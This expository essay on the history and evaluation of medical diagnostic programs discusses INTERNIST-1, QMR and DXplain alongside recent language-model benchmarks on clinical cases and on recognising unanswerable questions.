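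Miller's standard is the right one for deciding whether a hospital should buy a program, but it is less useful for finding out why the program fails. If a physician notices that QMR has missed an infection and corrects the mistake, the combined result of physician and program looks good and does not show the fault. The Calgary physicians found the case of the man with diabetes because they examined QMR's list by itself.

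### Language models on the same journal's cases

Evaluators now run similar tests on large language models, which learn from text and can read a case as ordinary prose. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected all 7,102 CPCs that the journal published between October 1923 and February 2025. From these and the journal's picture quizzes, they built CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks for language models. In the main task, which used 377 cases from 2015 onward, the model read the opening presentation of each case and gave a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses.

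OpenAI's o3 ranked the final diagnosis first in 60% of cases and in its top ten in 84%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro included it in the top ten in 78% of cases, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet in 69%, and the much older GPT-3.5 in 44%. Twenty internists who could search for information electronically ranked the correct diagnosis first in 24% of cases and in their top ten in 45%, but they worked on a different set of 302 cases, apparently the set from 2013 to 2023 used in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*.

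The experts who discussed the cases at the hospital had time to prepare, and they did much better than those general internists, who worked from the page. Buckley and colleagues compared o3 with the discussants on 5,673 cases going back to 1923. Among cases from the 1970s, the discussants were right in 82% and o3 in 85%. In the 2000s and 2010s, the figures were 86% and 87%. o3 therefore did roughly as well as the discussants and far better than the internists.

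The 60% and 84% can't be compared directly with INTERNIST-1's 58% because CPC-Bench gives credit for one final diagnosis per case, while Miller and colleagues counted every major diagnosis. If Case 30-1969 were in CPC-Bench with hepatitis as its final diagnosis, a model that named the hepatitis but missed its two complications would get full marks. CPC-Bench also has no equivalent of the 11 wrong diagnoses that counted against INTERNIST-1. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model separates several diseases in one patient.

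The language models also received the full text of each case, including the order of events, whereas INTERNIST-1 received only a list of findings. But the 1982 testers selected cases to match INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, and CPC-Bench did not select cases this way.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the models were trained on, and it may have included some of the published cases with their answers. The 1982 test did not have this problem. Buckley and colleagues tested the models on cases published after their training and found similar performance, which makes memorization a less likely explanation for the high scores.

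Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each list contained the correct diagnosis. It agreed with physicians on 86% of 1,467 lists they had already marked. Errors at that rate could affect a close comparison between two models, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 24% and 60%.

The language models' accuracy, like QMR's, depended on how far the investigation had gone. Buckley and colleagues divided each case into the successive events of the illness and asked for diagnoses after each one. o3 listed the correct diagnosis in only 27% of cases after the first event, and its accuracy rose by 29 percentage points by the fifth. Removing normal findings, such as a clear scan, lowered the share of correct first choices by about 4 to 5%. When o3 received only the images and tables, it put the right diagnosis first in 19% of cases. Much of its success therefore came from the written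 account, in which a physician had already selected and described the important findings.

### DXplain, 30 years later

DXplain, one of the four programs from the 1994 comparison, is still in use. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) tested it against ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. The cases had never appeared in print, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They seem to be the same cases that Friedman et al. used with QMR and Iliad.

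DXplain still needed someone to enter findings from a fixed vocabulary. Three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, entered those that at least two of the three had marked. All three physicians marked 91% of the findings, but they agreed much less on which were relevant to the diagnosis. In a sample of cases, all three chose only 20% of the findings that any of them thought relevant, and half were chosen by only one. A program that relies on one user to choose the important findings may therefore give different answers to different users.

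| Cases with the correct diagnosis, of 36 | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the first 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the first five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

These are DXplain's results with all the findings entered. None of the differences between the programs was statistically significant, and 36 cases are too few to show which was best. The language models date from early 2024, before o3, and Feldman and colleagues expected the results to change as models improved. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain. DXplain also had an advantage because its knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses.

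A list of 25 is again a lenient standard. In nearly half of DXplain's successes with laboratory results, the correct disease ranked sixth or lower. DXplain placed the correct disease among its first five in 39% of cases, which is close to QMR's 35 to 40% in the 1990s, although the cases were different.

Feldman and colleagues examined the nine cases in which DXplain missed the diagnosis, and several of the reasons resemble INTERNIST-1's faults. When a patient had a rare disease and mostly nonspecific findings, DXplain favored common diseases. Its profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of blood proteins, lacked an abnormal antibody that the patient had. A patient with bleeding around the brain had none of the classic findings and had been ill for two weeks, an unusually long time, and a scan showed no bleeding. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery,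 DXplain subtracted too much because the patient had felt chest pain for three weeks.

The language models and DXplain sometimes missed different cases. Counting every version of the cases the researchers tried, each language model listed the correct diagnosis in four of the nine cases DXplain missed. DXplain listed it in seven of the 12 cases ChatGPT-4 missed and nine of the 14 Gemini missed.

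## Could the program tell when it was likely to be wrong?

INTERNIST-1 gave doctors two signs that a diagnosis might be wrong. It could defer a diagnosis instead of concluding it, and it printed a list of findings that its leading diagnosis did not explain. In the 1982 test, the diagnoses it concluded were right somewhat more often than those it deferred, so a deferral may have been some indication of error. But neither sign could reliably show that the patient's disease was missing from the knowledge base, or that the program had attributed a finding to the wrong disease.

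### What the two signs showed

Pople explains that when the program deferred, it set the findings aside as though it had already decided that one of the diseases in the problem area was correct, without knowing which. A deferral therefore warned the doctor that the top disease might be wrong, but not that every disease in the problem area might be wrong.

The list of unexplained findings was more informative. In Case 30-1969, for example, the first "disregarding" list included a positive test for blood in the stool, which can mean bleeding in the gut. A doctor who accepted the diagnosis of hepatitis could see from the list that the blood still needed an explanation.

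However, a finding could be on this list for several reasons. Miller and colleagues mention two: the finding might be a red herring, or it might come from a second disease. The profile might also have omitted it by mistake, or the leading diagnosis might be wrong. The program printed the finding the same way in every case, so the doctor had to work out the reason.

The printed lists were also incomplete. In Case 30-1969, 11 of the 50 positive findings that the user entered, including the patient's histories of arthritis and peptic ulcer, appear in neither the "considering" nor the "disregarding" list of the first round. The paper doesn't explain why.

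Both lists contained only findings that the patient had. The program subtracted points for expected findings that were absent but did not print those findings in the transcript, so the doctor could not see from the lists when a patient lacked most of the usual findings of a disease. The signs were therefore least helpful with the atypical patients described earlier, whose diseases lost most of their points for absent findings.

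### How it could reach a firm diagnosis on weak evidence

The program considered only how far a disease's score was ahead of its competitors' scores, so it could conclude a disease with a low or even negative score. A minimum score would have kept it from reaching a conclusion when no disease fitted the patient well, but the builders did not set one.

The designers did not require a minimum score for a diagnosis because the decisive evidence sometimes comes only from a biopsy or an autopsy. Pople considered the program's ability to solve hard cases without such evidence, by ruling out the alternatives, one of its great strengths. A minimum score would have blocked some of those correct diagnoses. But ruling out alternatives works only if the right disease is among the candidates considered, and the program had no way to check whether it was.

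The program also lowered its standard when it ran out of useful questions. According to Pople, if this happened in pursuing mode, the program made a "peremptory conclusion" without the usual lead. In either of the other modes, it deferred. Under the published rules, pursuing mode began at a lead of 46 points. With no useful questions left, the program would therefore give a firm diagnosis at a lead of 46 but an unresolved list at 45.

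A single finding could provide such a lead. Suppose a finding has an import of 3 and an evoking strength of 4 for one disease, but is missing from the profile of another. The first disease gains 40 points and the other loses 10, so two diseases that were otherwise equal end up 50 points apart.

The program used this rule for the last diagnosis in Case 30-1969, hepatic encephalopathy. It had requested the glutamine level in the spinal fluid, but no fluid was available. A high level would have supported the diagnosis, and a normal one would probably have counted against it. Because the result was missing, the program concluded the diagnosis immediately.

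That decision was defensible in this patient. Miller and colleagues say that the program had already been close to the diagnosis, and doctors also have to make decisions without every test. The greater fault was that the printout used the same word, "conclude", for the encephalopathy as for the hepatitis, and included neither the score nor the lead. It also didn't show that the program had relaxed its criteria, which Miller and colleagues explained in a comment they added to the transcript.

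The program may have used the relaxed rule often in the 1982 test, because the user could not order new tests for a published case. In the transcript, the user answered "not available" to three of the seven specific questions. The paper doesn't report how many of the program's conclusions depended on the relaxed rule, so nobody can check whether those conclusions were wrong more often than the others.

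### Why later evidence could not correct a mistake

The program could not withdraw a diagnosis after concluding it. Suppose it concludes alcoholic hepatitis from the history, examination and blood tests, and the doctor then enters the results of a liver biopsy. The disease's profile lists two biopsy findings with a frequency of 5: patches of dead cells with inflammation, and a certain kind of white blood cell around the liver's small vessels and ducts. If both are absent, alcoholic hepatitis would have lost 60 points had the doctor entered the results before the conclusion, but entering them afterwards does not change the diagnosis.

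If the biopsy showed fatty change, which is also on the hepatitis profile, the program would mark it as explained by the hepatitis. It would add any biopsy finding that was not on the profile to the unexplained findings and look for another disease. Evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong could therefore lead to a second diagnosis without removing the first.

The order of questions made this problem worse. The program left invasive tests until last, which was safer for the patient, but these tests often give the strongest evidence. A biopsy result was therefore more likely than a symptom to arrive after the program had reached a diagnosis. A doctor who noticed the contradiction could presumably rerun the case with the biopsy result included from the start, but the program didn't prompt the doctor to do so.

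### Was the program overconfident?

A definitive diagnosis stated outright that the patient had the disease, so a high share of wrong ones would be a sign of overconfidence. The 1982 results allow this comparison:

| Wrong diagnoses | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among definitive diagnoses | 5 of 22 (23%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Among tentative diagnoses | 6 of 14 (43%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

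Nearly a quarter of the program's definitive diagnoses were wrong, which is too many for a doctor to accept them without checking. But the physicians' definitive diagnoses were wrong at least as often, so the test does not show that INTERNIST-1 was more overconfident than they were.

The program's definitive diagnoses were right in 17 of 22 instances (77%) and its tentative ones in 8 of 14 (57%). This suggests that the distinction gave the doctor some useful information. The discussants' tentative diagnoses, by contrast, were right about as often as their definitive ones.

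There were too few diagnoses to establish whether the program could tell when it was likely to be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the program's 23% runs from about 10% to 43%. If deferring were unrelated to whether the program was right, a gap between definitive and tentative diagnoses at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 18% of the time. Both calculations treat the diagnoses as independent, although several came from the same patient.

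Even taken at face value, deferring was a weak warning of error. The program deferred on six of its 11 wrong diagnoses and on eight of its 25 correct ones. Deferring also gave no warning about diseases the program never named, since there was no diagnosis for the doctor to question.

The testers had also removed every case with a major disease that was missing from the program's knowledge base, which probably made its conclusions look more reliable than they would have been in use. Including those cases would not have lowered the physicians' figures in the same way.

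### Which gaps could the program reveal?

If the patient's disease had no profile in the program's knowledge base, some of its findings might remain unexplained at the end. But a second disease or a stray finding would look the same. The program might also have already attributed most of the findings to other diseases, as in the earlier example where it diagnosed two wrong diseases instead of the one unlisted disease. It had no equivalent of QMR-DT's leak probability, which allowed for causes outside the knowledge base.

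A finding missing only from the right disease's profile still appeared among the unexplained findings. If the vocabulary had no phrase for a finding, the user knew it had been left out, but the program's output didn't show the omission.

The program's output did not show when a case required a kind of reasoning the program lacked. When it named a liver cancer instead of pancreatitis in Case 23-1969, its lists had no place for a warning that the answer depended on anatomy. They had no place for a warning about the order of events either. A doctor reading the output would see a diagnosis that appeared to account for the findings.

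Attributing a finding to the wrong disease was worse, because it made the output look better. Each such mistake, like the one over low potassium in Case 17-1969, shortened the list of unexplained findings that should have alerted the doctor.

Miller and colleagues' 1982 paper doesn't describe these faults as a failure to recognize uncertainty. Pople came closer to doing so that year. He wrote that the program could not "consciously question the validity of the postulated problem focus", meaning that it could not check whether it was considering the right set of diseases. He also wrote that it sometimes "thinks" (his quotation marks) everything has been explained when it has not.

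His first criticism needs qualifying, because INTERNIST-1 often moved to a different set of diseases, but only when another disease had overtaken the leading one. If the right disease had no profile, or an earlier diagnosis had already accounted for its main evidence, nothing would trigger the move.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

The builders of QMR responded by relying more on the physician to notice errors. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, rejected a model in which the program receives the facts of a case and delivers a diagnosis, as an oracle would. They thought this ambitious model had contributed to doctors' reluctance to use diagnostic programs, and they described how their views had changed between INTERNIST-1 and QMR. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, a response to their paper, describes the model that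 replaced it as more interactive and under the user's control.

QMR made some errors easier to notice because it could criticize a physician's proposed diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the 1987 commentary, argued that a program could check whether a physician's plan was reasonable far more easily than it could create one. It also argued that physicians could not reasonably rely on a program that didn't explain its conclusions.

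Physicians were well placed to catch some of the errors because they knew the order in which the symptoms had appeared, could examine the patient again, and knew which facts they had been unable to enter. One such error was QMR's failure to identify the infection in the Calgary patient with diabetes.

But physicians often consult a diagnostic program because the case is difficult. If the patient has a rare disease that the physician has never seen, the physician may not notice an incomplete profile or a missing diagnosis. The program then depends on the physician's judgment in a case where the physician needs help.

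Physicians can also misread the warning signs. Pople writes that they tend to accept new facts that fit their expectations without much scrutiny. When a fact doesn't fit, they may repeat the test, attribute the fact to another problem, or dismiss it as a red herring. A doctor who already believes a diagnosis may treat QMR's list of unexplained findings in the same way. Pople thought that consulting other specialists could help by bringing a different view of the problem, and that most programs of the time did not offer such a view.

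The physician could introduce errors as well. Bankowitz and colleagues studied how six physicians entered the same published cases into QMR, and also compared their entries with those of an expert who had helped develop the program. The mean predictive value of the physicians' positive findings was 0.70, so roughly three in ten of the positive findings they entered did not match the expert's. If a user leaves out an important finding, it can't appear on any list of unexplained findings, and the user has no reason to look for it.

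### Did physicians catch the program's mistakes?

The 1999 study by Friedman et al. gives some evidence of how physicians did when they made the final decision. The share of cases in which participants listed the correct diagnosis rose by about six percentage points after they used QMR or Iliad, so on average the programs helped more than they harmed. But participants' lists still lacked the correct diagnosis in more than half of the cases.

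The gain is a net figure, so it doesn't show how often the programs misled someone. A 6-percentage-point gain could mean that participants added the correct diagnosis in 6% of cases and never dropped it, or that they added it in 12% and dropped it in 6%. In the second situation, the programs would have made some patients' diagnoses worse.

The measure could also miss harm when a participant kept the correct diagnosis but added a wrong one from the program. The participant would still count as successful, although the wrong diagnosis might lead to an unnecessary test. Such suggestions were common in the 1994 comparison of four programs, where experts judged most of the suggestions irrelevant, leaving the user to reject them.

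To find out whether physicians are a good safeguard, researchers would need to separate the cases in which the program listed the right disease from those in which it did not. They could then count how often physicians rejected a wrong list and how often a wrong list led them to abandon a correct diagnosis. The overall percentage of correct diagnoses before and after the consultation combines these effects.

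### Do language models notice that the right answer is missing?

Researchers have recently asked a similar question about large language models. *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a test of metacognition, which here means judging the limits of one's own knowledge. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, based mainly on an existing set of medical examination questions. Each has four ordinary answers plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Some questions can't be answered, including a group about a fictional organ called the Glianorex.

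Unlike INTERNIST-1, language models can answer "None of the above", but they don't always do so when they should. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports results for two recent models, Jev and GPT-6 Sol:

| Questions on which the model chose the right option | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ordinary answers was right | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| "None of the above" was right | 53.9% | 73.9% |
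| "I don't know" was right | 10.5% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol was better than Jev at answering ordinary questions and at noticing that the right answer was absent, but it was no better at saying that it didn't know. On the 100 questions about the invented organ, Jev chose an ordinary answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" only 10 times. Jev was right 17 of the 18 times it chose "I don't know". A user could therefore trust that answer, but could conclude very little when Jev chose a different one.

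Instructions make a large difference. GPT-4o, an older model, recognized 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt, and 44% to 52% with prompts warning that some questions might be unanswerable. Jev and GPT-6 Sol received no such warning, so their low scores may partly reflect the usual exam rule of picking the best answer. A doctor could include a warning with every case, but would also need to know how often it made the model refuse a question it could have answered correctly.

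*Could you be wrong* (2025) argues that a model's failure to choose "I don't know" doesn't prove that it lacks metacognition. In one example, ChatGPT answered a question about an organ called the Glianorex. When the user then asked "could you be wrong", it said that the organ was fictional and gave other reasons for doubt, including missing context. The model could evidently produce the relevant doubts, but only when asked. This is a limitation for doctors, who may not ask if they see no reason to doubt an answer. The follow-up question is also useful only if it produces more serious doubts about wrong answers than about right ones.

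*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) is more favorable to the models, but it tests a different ability. It uses invented cases in which the evidence favors one of two diagnoses to varying degrees, and measures whether a model's stated confidence rises as the evidence becomes clearer and falls when information is missing or conflicting. INTERNIST-1 had a crude version of this ability, since its top diagnosis also had a smaller lead when the evidence for two diseases was closely balanced. A model could do well on such cases and still fail to recognize that a patient has neither disease.
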